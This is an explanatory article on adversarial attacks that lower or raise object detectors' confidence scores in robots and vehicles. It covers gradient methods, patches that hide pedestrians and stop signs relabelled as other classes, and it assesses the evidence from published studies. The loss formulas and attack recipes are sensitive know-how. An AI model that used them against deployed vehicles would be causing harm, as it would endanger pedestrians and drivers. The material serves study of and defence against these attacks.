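# Adversarial attacks on the confidence scores of object detectors in robots and vehicles

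## What a confidence score is and what a robot does with it

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a box that marks where the object is, a class such as pedestrian or stop sign, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, drones and robot arms use these lists to find what they should avoid, follow or pick up, but only after software discards the entries whose scores fall below a confidence threshold. An attack on the confidence score deliberately changes a scene, or the signal that reaches a sensor, so that a score crosses that threshold.

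Suppose a car's detector drops any detection that scores below a threshold of 0.5. In one frame it gives a pedestrian at the kerb a score of 0.86 and keeps the pedestrian on its list. In the next frame it gives the same pedestrian 0.31 and drops the detection, even though the box and class may still be correct. A shadow or a passing cyclist can lower the score this way, and so can a pattern computed for that purpose and printed on the pedestrian's coat. The software that uses the list has no direct way to tell these causes apart, because it receives only the remaining detections.

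### From the image to the movement

The network first turns the pixels into a fixed number of candidate boxes, usually far more than there are objects. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a family of fast detectors common in robotics. This first version divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) uses three grids of different fineness with three boxes per cell, which gives 3 × (10² + 20² + 40²) = 6,300 candidates for an image of 320 by 320 pixels. Nearly all of them cover road, wall or sky, and a working detector scores these close to zero, so the threshold removes them.

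The remaining boxes tend to come in clusters. The pedestrian may have three, with scores of 0.86, 0.81 and 0.62. The software tells duplicates from neighbouring objects by measuring how much the boxes overlap, usually with intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 200 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats the step with the next remaining box. Here it leaves only the box at 0.86. An attacker who wants to hide the pedestrian has to push every box around the person below the confidence threshold, because if only the best box loses its score, NMS keeps the box at 0.81 instead.

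The output list then goes to a tracker, the software that links detections across frames. It predicts where each known object should now be, matches new boxes to those predictions, and keeps an object in its list for a short while when no box matches. Many trackers also wait for several matching detections before they accept a new object. One frame at 0.31 therefore may not affect what the car does, but a long run of such frames probably would. The planner then takes the tracked objects, with their estimated positions and speeds, and computes a path for the machine. In many designs the planner does not receive the score, so it treats a pedestrian as either present or absent. A simple robot may have no tracker and may stop or grasp based on a single detection.

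### How detectors compute the score

The last layer of a detector produces logits, which are numbers without an upper or lower bound. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps one logit to a value between 0 and 1, so a logit of 1.8 becomes 0.86 and a logit of −0.8 becomes 0.31. Families of detectors differ in what their logits represent and how they combine them, so the quantity an attacker has to change also differs.

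**Objectness times class score.** The earlier YOLO models give each box two kinds of score. An objectness score expresses whether the box contains any object, and a class score expresses which class that object would be. In YOLOv3 each box comes with 85 numbers: four coordinates, one objectness score and 80 class scores, one for each class in COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs. Redmon and Farhadi used a separate sigmoid for each class because labels such as "woman" and "person" can both be true of one box. The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the class score. With an objectness of 0.90 and a pedestrian score of 0.95, it is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, the 0.86 of the opening example. If objectness alone falls to 0.33, the confidence score drops to 0.31. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would lose the pedestrian with an objectness just under 0.53. Since objectness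 multiplies every class score in the box, an attacker who lowers it lowers the confidence scores for all classes.

**Class scores alone.** Later YOLO models drop the objectness score, though accounts conflict on whether YOLOv8, released in January 2023, still had one. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes a separate objectness output, whereas *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) states that the model no longer has an independent objectness branch. The 2026 account is very likely right. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) built attacks on 28 detectors. They minimised objectness only for the YOLOv7 group and targeted the highest class score for YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLO-NAS. The 2023 review also lists box and class losses for training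 YOLOv8, but no objectness loss. In a model without an objectness score, the class score is the confidence score, and the pedestrian's fall from 0.86 to 0.31 is a fall of about 2.6 in a single logit.

**A softmax with a background class.** Faster R-CNN, the best-known two-stage detector, first looks for regions that may contain an object. As described in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), it places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors, at each of roughly 2,400 positions, about 21,600 in all. A small network gives each anchor an objectness score, and a few hundred of the resulting proposals go on to the second stage. This stage comes from an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (2015), and ends in a softmax over the object classes plus one catch-all class for background. A softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total,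 so the scores sum to 1 and the classes exclude one another, as *A Robust Learning Approach to Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2019) explains.

This coupling lets an attacker lower one class's score by raising another outcome's logit, which does not work with separate sigmoids. In a detector with only three outcomes and logits of 3 for pedestrian, 0 for car and 1 for background, the pedestrian scores 0.84. If an attacker raises the background logit to 4, the pedestrian score falls to 0.27, even though the network's evidence for a pedestrian is as strong as before. An attacker can also target the first stage, because the softmax only scores regions that the first stage proposes.

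Detectors of the DETR type replace the thousands of candidate boxes with a small, fixed set of slots. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) used 100. Each slot starts from a query, a learned vector that gathers information from the whole image, and outputs one box and one softmax over the classes plus "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one slot, and the loss pushes every unpaired slot towards "no object". This teaches the network not to report the same pedestrian twice, so it doesn't need non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicates. Carion and colleagues tested this by applying NMS to the output of each decoder layer. NMS improved the first layer's output, because the slots had not yet exchanged information, but slightly worsened the output of the last layers by deleting correct boxes.

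The number of queries effectively caps the number of objects the detector can report, according to *MDETR* (2021). The original DETR uses the same queries for every image, while several later variants derive them from the image, according to *NMS Strikes Back* (2022). Some models of this type also drop the softmax. RT-DETR, a fast variant among the 28 detectors of Bayer and colleagues, instead applies sigmoids to its class scores, much like a late YOLO model.

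The two lines have since begun to merge. The overview *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025; current version September 2026) reports that YOLO26 can run without NMS. In its successor, YOLO27, the two compact models can run with or without NMS, and the medium and large models use queries and a transformer decoder, as DETR does. A description of how YOLO scores an object therefore needs to specify the version and, for YOLO27, the model size.

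**Image-text similarity.** Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever the user names in text, such as "person" or "red toolbox", rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. A text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and the detector computes a vector for each candidate box. To score a box against a phrase, the detector measures how closely the two vectors align, then typically multiplies that similarity by a learned factor and passes it through a sigmoid or a softmax. The score therefore depends on the wording as well as the image, so "pedestrian" and "person" can produce different scores for the same box, and a threshold that works well for one phrase may work badly for another.

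### Why 0.86 does not mean 86 per cent

A score of 0.86 can be read as an 86 per cent chance that the detection is correct only if the detector is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated detector, scores match the frequency of correct detections, so about 80 per cent of all detections scored 0.8 are correct. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan, 2023) counts a detection as correct if its class is right and the IoU between its box and the true box exceeds a chosen threshold. The same detector can therefore be well calibrated at a low threshold and overconfident at a high one.

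Pathiraja and colleagues measured the average gap between score and precision and found that modern detectors are poorly calibrated, both on images similar to their training data and on images from other conditions. They worked with two quite different designs, FCOS and a DETR variant, so the problem does not seem specific to one architecture.

Part of the reason is the training target. In the first YOLO, the target for box confidence is the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. A box that always finds the pedestrian but fits loosely, with an IoU of 0.7, should therefore get a confidence of about 0.7. The score combines what the object is with how well the box fits, and no single probability can express both. Even perfect calibration would hold only on average over ordinary images, with no guarantee for an image that someone has picked or built because the detector fails on it.

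Common benchmarks do little to reveal the problem. They are based on precision, the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over classes is the mean average precision (mAP). COCO also averages over several IoU requirements. Redmon and Farhadi objected that only the rank order of the scores within each class affects the result. If every score were halved, mAP would stay the same as long as the evaluation kept the low-scoring boxes. But a car with a threshold of 0.5 would then detect nothing, including the pedestrian whose score fell from 0.86 to 0.43.

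A practice that improves a detector's benchmark result can be unsuitable for a robot. When a slot's top answer was "no object", Carion and colleagues replaced it with the runner-up class and that class's lower score, which raised average precision by 2 points. Such doubtful boxes improve the benchmark result as long as they rank below the good ones, but a robot would have to discard most of them. For a different task, in which each pixel gets exactly one label, the same researchers discarded every prediction that scored below 0.85.

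Choosing a threshold means trading missed objects against false detections. At 0.3, the car in the opening example would have kept its pedestrian in both frames. It would also have kept any reflection, poster or shrub that scored 0.35, and a car that brakes hard for a shrub endangers whoever is driving behind it. At 0.9, it would have lost the pedestrian in both frames. A low threshold also makes it harder for an attacker to hide real objects but easier to insert false ones, and a high threshold does the reverse.

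### What an attacker changes, and what an attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Research on such inputs began with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. From 2017, researchers turned to detectors, where an attack has to deal with many boxes and scores at once.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, write the altered image as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ the perturbation. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises an adversarial loss, a number that gets smaller as the detector's output approaches what the attacker wants:

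δ* = arg min L_adv(x + δ, y), subject to d(x + δ, x) < ε.

Here y is the true content of the image, d measures how far the altered image is from the original, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most change the attacker allows. A budget may cap the change to any single pixel, which keeps the perturbation faint. For an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region, the budget limits the area instead, and the attacker can use any colours within it. Bayer and colleagues used square patches with sides three quarters the length of the shorter side of the person's box. On a box of 100 by 200 pixels, such a patch covers 28 per cent of the surface, about as much as a large print on a shirt.

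Attackers usually find δ using the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image in small steps against the gradient.

Computing the exact gradient requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its architecture and weights. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish this from grey-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge, and black-box attacks, where the attacker has none but may still be able to submit images and read the boxes and scores returned. A common alternative to direct access is a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises the perturbation on one or more substitute models and uses it against the unknown one. This is often the realistic option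 against a vehicle whose software is secret, and how much of a white-box attack's effect remains after the transfer is one of the main uncertainties in judging the danger.

Bayer and colleagues optimised 280 patches to hide people, ten on each of 28 detectors. They pasted each patch digitally onto people in test photographs and measured how much mAP every detector lost. Many patches also worked well on detectors they had not been optimised on. Patches from larger models usually transferred better than those from smaller models of the same group, while those from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly. On one of the two test sets, patches of random noise caused almost no loss, so covering part of a person does not by itself explain the losses there, although plain mid-grey squares had some effect on every detector.

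Attacks may transfer less well in the field than in this study. All 28 detectors were trained on COCO, and Bayer and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks transferred better between models that had more training data in common. A manufacturer's detector, trained on private driving footage, shares less with any public substitute. The patches in this study were also never printed or captured by a camera.

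Attacks also differ in their goals. A hiding attack stops the detector from reporting a real object by pushing the true class's score below the threshold in every box around it. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there by raising the score of a box over empty road or blank wall. A relabelling attack makes the detector report an object as the wrong class, such as a stop sign as a speed limit sign, so the wrong class's score must clear the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues call these vanishing, fabrication and miscategorisation. They also list an attack on speed, which floods the detector with phantom boxes until NMS takes too long for real-time use. A detector that runs without NMS could not be slowed this way.

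## How a perturbation lowers the score of the true object

To hide the pedestrian of the opening example, an attacker treats the confidence score as a function of the image and searches for the change in the pixels that lowers it fastest. For one box of an early YOLO model, this function is

s(x) = o · c = σ(z_o(x)) · σ(z_c(x)).

Here x is the image, o is the objectness score, c is the class score for pedestrian, and z_o and z_c are the logits of o and c.

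### Following the gradient downhill

A sigmoid with the value p has the slope p(1 − p), and the chain rule then gives the gradient of the score:

∇s = s · [(1 − o) · ∇z_o + (1 − c) · ∇z_c].

Each gradient has three entries for every pixel of a colour image. The pedestrian's box has o = 0.90 and c = 0.95, so ∇z_o has a weight of 0.10 and ∇z_c has a weight of 0.05. At the start, a small drop in the objectness logit therefore lowers the score twice as much as an equal drop in the class logit.

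The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, the procedure that also serves for training, and takes a step:

x ← x − α · sign(∇s).

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount α in the direction that lowers the score. The attacker then clips any value that falls outside the valid image range or exceeds the perturbation budget, and computes a new gradient for the changed image. The attacker repeats these steps until the score is low enough or the iterations run out. This method is called projected gradient descent, and attacks on detectors differ mainly in the quantity they use it to minimise.

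An objectness of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.20. If the class score stays at 0.95, the product falls below a threshold of 0.5 once objectness is under 0.526, a logit of 0.11, so the objectness logit must drop by about 2.1. For a threshold of 0.25, objectness must fall below 0.263, a logit drop of about 3.2. An attacker who lowers only the class logit must lower it by 2.7 for the 0.5 threshold and 3.9 for the 0.25 threshold. An attacker who lowers both logits equally must lower each by about 1.6 to get below 0.5.

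An attacker who can alter the whole image needs only faint changes to lower the score. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels holds 519,168 values. Suppose that moving one value across its full range shifts the objectness logit by 0.001 on average. Moving every value by one brightness step out of 255, each in the direction that lowers the logit, would then lower it by 519,168 × 0.001 / 255, or about 2.0, which is almost enough to bring the score down to the 0.5 threshold. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has only 30,000 values, and each would have to move by about 18 steps to lower the logit by 2.1. This arithmetic assumes that the logit changes linearly with the pixel values, which is accurate only for small changes, so attackers take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

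Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, observed that the lower they set the threshold on YOLOv8, the more they had to distort the images to reach the same success rate. In one example, after 90 iterations, the detector reported nothing at a threshold of 0.50 but still reported objects, though inaccurately, at 0.25.

### Which score to minimise

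The product of objectness and class score seems the natural target, because the detector applies its threshold to that product. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) compared it with objectness alone and class score alone on YOLOv2. They pasted a patch onto pedestrians in photographs, randomly varied its size, angle, noise and brightness, and optimised it to lower the highest score in each image. They used the detector's boxes on the clean photographs as ground truth, so recall without a patch was 100 per cent by construction.

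At a threshold of 0.4, the detector found 87.14 per cent of the people when they carried a patch of random noise. It found 77.58 per cent with a patch that minimised the class score, 39.31 per cent with one that minimised the product of the class and objectness scores, and 26.46 per cent with one that minimised the objectness score alone.

Thys and colleagues found that minimising the class score tends to make the detector assign the person to another class. Even one of the patches they trained to minimise the product of class score and objectness came to resemble a teddy bear, a separate class in COCO. Such a patch transfers less well to detectors that never learned that class. This may also explain why minimising the product worked less well than minimising objectness alone, since the optimiser can easily reduce the product by lowering the class score, which leads to a less effective patch.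 However, they give only one result per loss, and this kind of optimisation can produce different patches from different starting patterns, so the 13-point gap between product and objectness is less certain than the much larger gap between objectness and class score.

In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) also favoured targeting objectness when attacking YOLOv3. The detector's training loss has separate parts for class, box position and objectness, and in preliminary experiments they found that the objectness part had the largest impact on an attack's success. They give no figures for these experiments, so their finding adds only a little support to the 2019 result.

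The attacker must also decide how to combine the many boxes around one object. The pedestrian had three, with scores of 0.86, 0.81 and 0.62. If the loss is the highest score, the gradient comes from the 0.86 box alone until that box drops under 0.81, and then from whichever box leads. A sum or an average lowers all three together, but it also spends part of the perturbation budget on boxes that the threshold already discards. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, avoided this by summing only the excess over the threshold t:

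L = Σ_i Σ_k max(0, s_ik − t),

where s_ik is the score of box i for class k. At t = 0.5 the pedestrian's boxes contribute 0.36 + 0.31 + 0.12 = 0.79, and the third box leaves the sum as soon as it falls below 0.5. The sum runs over all classes, so a box that turns from a pedestrian into a confident teddy bear still counts, and the optimiser gains nothing from the switch.

Wu and colleagues drew thin asteroid-shaped or grid-shaped patterns inside the objects' boxes, covering at most 2 per cent of the image's pixels. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector reported no box at all. One of their patterns succeeded on every image with YOLOv4 and on 78.8 per cent of images with Faster R-CNN. Nguyen and colleagues describe other attacks that add a term for the box itself, for instance to reduce its IoU with the true box.

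### Why a neighbouring box often survives

If an attack lowers the score of only the 0.86 box, the detector still finds the object, because NMS then keeps the neighbouring box at 0.81. Neighbouring boxes depend on almost the same pixels, so a change that lowers one score usually lowers the others, but not necessarily by enough to hide the object.

In a two-stage detector, the perturbation also changes which regions the first stage proposes. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem with Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. If they attacked only the original image's proposals, of which there were about 300, the perturbed image could produce new proposals that the network still classified correctly. They therefore raised the IoU threshold of the first stage's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, which left about 3,000 proposals per image. Most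 boxes that the detector might produce then lay within a few pixels of an attacked proposal and were misclassified too.

Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), was to their knowledge the first systematic attack on detectors, and it can alter every pixel of the image. It assigns a randomly chosen wrong class to each proposal that covers an object, and minimises

L = Σ_n (z_true,n − z_wrong,n),

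the difference between the logits of the true and the wrong class, summed over the proposals n. In every iteration DAG drops the proposals that the network already gets wrong and computes the gradient for the rest. It then scales the step so that no pixel value moves by more than half a brightness step. Two Faster R-CNN models needed 47 and 41 iterations on average.

On PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes, DAG lowered the mAP of one of these models from 69.14 to 5.92 per cent. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, mAP fell only to 68.68 per cent, so the attack's effect comes from the pattern, not the amount of noise. The perturbations transferred poorly between architectures. Perturbations made for a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) lowered the first model's mAP only to 66.01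 per cent.

DAG pushes each proposal towards a wrong class, so even at an mAP of 5.92 per cent the detector probably still listed many objects under wrong labels. A hiding attack can use the same principle with a different target. The loss of Wu and colleagues does this by covering every box that could still detect the object and dropping a box once it fails to.

The search takes longer when objects overlap. In an image where an orange lay within a person's box, Pham and colleagues needed about 580 iterations to remove all detections at a threshold of 0.50, compared with 90 for the image with separate objects. This is probably because pixels in the shared area have to lower two scores at once, and their gradients can conflict. The comparison uses only one image of each kind, but Pham and colleagues also name overlapping boxes as a general weakness of their method.

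### Patches that do not touch the object

A patch on a wall can affect the score of a pedestrian several metres away because a box's logits also depend on pixels outside the box. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring values, so after many layers a single output depends on a large part of the image, called its receptive field. In ordinary images this context is useful, since an upright shape on a pavement is more likely to be a pedestrian than the same shape on a roof. But because the output depends on this context, the gradient also has entries outside the box, which an attacker can exploit. These entries tend to be smaller than those inside the box, as Wu and colleagues found when they mapped the gradients of their loss. They suggest that Faster R-CNN resisted their patterns better than YOLOv4 because its features have smaller receptive fields, which is plausible, but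 they did not test this separately.

In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) placed a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top left corner of each image. They optimised this patch using the detector's own training loss, with the patch labelled as the only object in the scene, so the loss should fall when the detector detects the patch and nothing else. On PASCAL VOC, a patch without a target class lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 2.90 per cent. For YOLO, they report a fall from 65.7 per cent to 0, but their own figures for the 20 classes average 3.4 per cent.

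Liu and colleagues tested DPatch only on digital images. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) found that they had never clipped the patch's colours to the range that an image can hold, so nobody could print such a patch. Lee and Kolter repeated the attack on YOLOv3 and compared it with a simpler one, which maximises the training loss for the real objects. In the simpler attack, every grid cell that contains part of a real object contributes to the gradient. Lee and Kolter suspect that with the DPatch loss, the optimiser can stop making progress once the detector recognises the patch, even if all the other detections remain.

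| mAP of YOLOv3 on COCO, in per cent | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch loss, unclipped colours | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
| DPatch loss, clipped colours | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter's loss, unclipped colours | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lee and Kolter's loss, clipped colours | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

Clipping does not explain the whole difference between the pairs of rows. The unclipped patches were always in the same corner and the same size, while the clipped ones had to work at random positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels.

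Lee and Kolter also printed a patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam. The patch hid objects from the detector without covering them, even when they were moving, but it affected distant objects less and failed on those detected with high enough confidence. They concluded that a well-made sign on a pavement might hide all pedestrians, cars and street signs from an autonomous car.

Later tests make that conclusion look too strong. A detector can lose mAP because it misses real objects, but also because it reports false ones with high scores. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) separated these two causes on YOLOv2, using only images in which no object of interest touched the patch. Average precision for people fell from 76.13 per cent without a patch to 10.56 per cent with a patch optimised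 by Lee and Kolter's method, but was 74.36 per cent when they ignored false detections on the patch. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from these false detections, and the detector still found the real people.

Another method in the same test, by Saha and colleagues, directly minimises the probability of one chosen class. It did suppress real people at a distance and lowered average precision to 59.47 per cent even without the false detections. The effect covered almost a quarter of the image but nearly disappeared when Labarbarie and colleagues moved the patch to the opposite corner or switched to a YOLOv2 with different weights.

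However, their measure could miss a large drop in confidence. They counted every box that scored above 0.0005, and average precision depends on how the boxes rank, so a pedestrian whose score fell from 0.86 to 0.31 could still count as found. Their maps of the average person probability make such a drop unlikely, because they also show that Lee and Kolter's patch had little effect on the rest of the image. But neither team reports how many real objects away from the patch fell below a threshold that a robot would use.

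Pavlitskaya and colleagues counted the objects that YOLOv3 detected with a confidence score above 0.5 when the image contained an adversarial patch of 100 by 100 pixels, and compared the count with that for a plain white patch in the same place. A patch trained and tested in the centre of the image removed 95 per cent of the detections, but shifting it by as little as one pixel reduced this to about 18 per cent. Patches trained at random positions removed between 72 and 74 per cent. The patches could overlap objects, and the comparison with a white patch corrects only for what they cover. The figures therefore combine the effect on objects that the patch overlaps with the effect on objects elsewhere in the image.

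The effect has been harder to produce outdoors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), researchers used a drone to photograph patches meant to suppress detections of neighbouring objects, but found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. This evidence suggests that a vehicle passing such a patch is more likely to detect an object that is not there than to miss a distant pedestrian.

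### Detectors without objectness, without NMS or with text queries

The attacks from 2017 to 2022 targeted detectors that are now several generations old. In a model without an objectness score, a hiding attack has to lower the class score and raise the background score if there is one, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The pedestrian's score of 0.86 is then a single sigmoid output with a logit of 1.8, which has to drop by 1.8 to get below a threshold of 0.5 and by 2.9 to get below 0.25. These drops are slightly smaller than those for objectness, but the same drop can be harder to achieve in one model than in another. The attacker also can no longer lower all classes at once by lowering one number. As the pedestrian score falls, the cyclist score may rise and keep the box on the list, so the loss has to include the highest class score, as it did in the attacks of Bayer and colleagues.

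Pham and colleagues used a more general method that needs no objectness score. It raises whatever training loss the detector uses, changes only pixels inside the boxes the detector currently predicts, and stops when no boxes remain or the distortion reaches a set limit. On COCO images at a threshold of 0.50, this lowered the mAP of the largest YOLOv8 model from 40.02 to 0.05 per cent. The mAP of Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet (a one-stage detector) and a detector built on the Swin Transformer fell to 0.30 per cent or less.

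Some of these perturbations also transferred well. Those for the largest YOLOv8 lowered the Swin model from 32.47 to 8.57 per cent, whereas those for the smallest YOLOv8 left the largest YOLOv8 at 29.52 per cent. Pham and colleagues infer that large models yield more general perturbations, much as Bayer and colleagues found for patches. Their example images also point to a simpler cause, which is that the perturbations for large models were stronger. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the original and the altered image was 0.9996 for the smallest model and 0.9436 for the largest. Their claim that their perturbations transfer far better than DAG's has even weaker support, because the two sets of figures come from different source models and different target detectors.

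Hiding an object should be easier in a detector without NMS, because there are no suppressed duplicates to replace the best box when its score falls, and DETR has only 100 slots instead of thousands of candidates. But the slots exchange information, so another slot might detect a pedestrian that the first one misses, and a thorough test would still minimise the highest score over all slots. Each slot can also use information from the whole image, which may give a patch far from the object more influence than it has on a convolutional network. The experiments of Liu and colleagues, Lee and Kolter, and Labarbarie and colleagues cannot show whether these effects occur, because they used only convolutional detectors.

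An open-vocabulary detector scores a box by comparing its vector v with the vector w of a phrase, for example as

s = σ(k · sim(v(x), w) + b),

with a learned factor k and offset b. The phrase's vector stays fixed while the attacker changes the image, so the gradient runs through v alone. If k is 20, a fall of about 0.1 in similarity lowers the logit by 2.1. The difficulty for the attacker is that the user chooses the words. A perturbation that lowers the score for "pedestrian" may leave "person" above the threshold, and to be reliable it has to lower the scores for all the phrases that the robot might use. How well existing attacks work on such models is a matter for measurement, and Nguyen and colleagues included detectors with vision-language pretraining in their evaluation.

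All the experiments with figures above predate YOLO26 and YOLO27. These models also compute a score that changes smoothly with the pixels, which is all the gradient method needs, so an attacker with full access to one of them could very likely hide objects from it in a digital image. We cannot infer from results on YOLOv8 and older models how strong the perturbation would have to be, or how much of its effect a perturbation made on an older model would keep on these newer ones.

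## How a perturbation raises the score of a wrong class or invents an object

To make a detector report a stop sign as a speed limit sign, an attacker has to lower one class score and raise another in the same place. Suppose a detector with a softmax assigns logits of 4 for stop sign, 1 for speed limit and 0 for background to a box over the sign. The scores are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If a perturbation moves the stop sign logit to 2 and the speed limit logit to 3, the scores become 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector now reports only a speed limit sign.

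In a detector with independent sigmoids, logits of 2 and 3 give scores of 0.88 for stop sign and 0.95 for speed limit. Both pass the threshold of 0.5, and because NMS deletes overlapping boxes only within a class, the detector may report two different signs in the same place. To remove the stop sign label, the attacker would have to push its logit below 0. Software that keeps only the best class of each box would drop the label once speed limit scored higher, but a neighbouring box could still have it.

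A detector that uses a softmax can also report one object as two classes, because the softmax makes classes compete only within a single box. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) tested Faster R-CNN on a printed stop sign with a pattern designed to be detected as a person. In one photograph, taken from close by at a steep angle, the detector reported both a stop sign with a confidence of 0.93 and a person with a confidence of 0.62.

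### Why a chosen wrong label is harder to get than no label

In the softmax example, suppose the perturbation lowers only the stop sign logit. The stop sign score drops below 0.5 once the logit has fallen by 2.7, but the speed limit score passes 0.5 only after the logit has fallen by 3.5. The detector reports nothing between these two values, so a relabelling attack that is too weak to change the label can still hide the sign.

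To make a detector give a sign a particular wrong label, an attacker also has to meet every condition of a hiding attack, since each box over the sign must lose the true label. At least one box must carry the chosen label with a high enough score, and must do so in many frames if a tracker is to accept it. An arbitrary wrong label can arise by accident, as it did with the patches that Thys and colleagues optimised to lower the class score.

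Early tests showed that an attack's success against a classifier is weak evidence that it will work against a detector. A classifier always returns some label, so any error it makes on a stop sign means giving it the wrong label. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) describes a test of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on images and videos of signs that had fooled a classifier. Both detectors found every sign in the still images, and in the videos they generally detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

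Chen and colleagues then optimised against the detector itself. In each iteration they ran the first stage of Faster R-CNN, held its region proposals fixed, and minimised

L = (1/m) Σ_i L_cls(r_i, y′) + k · ‖x′ − x₀‖².

Here L_cls is the classification loss for the chosen wrong class y′ in proposal r_i, m is the number of proposals, and the last term measures how far the altered sign x′ is from the original x₀. A small k allows a stronger and more conspicuous pattern. The attack averages the loss over random backgrounds, sizes and rotations, and changes only the red area of the sign so that people can still read the white letters.

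The experiment used three printed stop signs: one with the target class "person", one with "sports ball" and one with no target class. Each was photographed indoors at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 1.5 to 12 metres and up to 60 degrees. The detector gave the person sign its intended label in 13 of the 15 photographs and the sports ball sign in 6, often labelling the latter a cake instead. For each of these two signs, the top label was something other than "stop sign" in 14 photographs. Less conspicuous versions of the person and sports ball signs got their intended labels in only 2 and 4 photographs, respectively.

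Chen and colleagues counted every detection that scored at least 0.3, instead of the usual 0.5, and described this as stricter for the attacker. The lower threshold makes hiding a sign harder, but it makes relabelling one easier because the wrong label needs to score only 0.3. Four of the 13 person detections scored between 0.41 and 0.49, so at a threshold of 0.5 the success rate for the person sign would have been 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent.

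They also drove slowly towards each altered sign in a car park, starting about 60 metres away, with a real stop sign beside it as a control. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, so distance alone does not explain why it missed the altered ones.

| Sign in the driving test | Frames | Stop sign | Intended class | Another class | No detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class "person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 0 | 214 |
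| Target class "sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| No target class | 367 | 0 | – | 6 | 361 |

All three patterns removed the stop sign label almost completely, but the intended class appeared in only 47 and 36 per cent of the frames. This is good evidence that keeping a chosen wrong score high is the difficult part, although it comes from one detector and one drive per sign. Comparing how often a single sign loses its true label with how often it gets the intended one would be weaker evidence, because under this criterion a sign that gets the intended label has also lost the true one.

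The choice of target class also affects whether an attack works. Chen and colleagues picked "person" and "sports ball" because such objects are roughly similar to a stop sign in size and shape. They also noticed that the detector could not detect some classes, such as trucks, when the object was small, so a distant sign would be hard to relabel as a truck.

The sign without a target class failed almost completely against seven other detectors, which still found a stop sign in 12 to 15 of the 15 indoor photographs. For the sign meant to be detected as a person, the number ranged from 1 to 15, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues counted only whether each detector still reported a stop sign, so these figures do not show how often the other detectors reported a person.

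Many published success rates for altered signs count hiding and relabelling together. In *Natural AE*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) made road signs whose changes look like wear from rain and sunlight, and reported success rates of up to 73 per cent indoors and 82 per cent outdoors against Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Their attack had no target class and only required the detector's output to differ from the true label, so these rates do not separate missed signs from mislabelled ones. A car might respond quite differently to a missed stop sign than to a false speed limit.

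### Lifting a candidate out of the background

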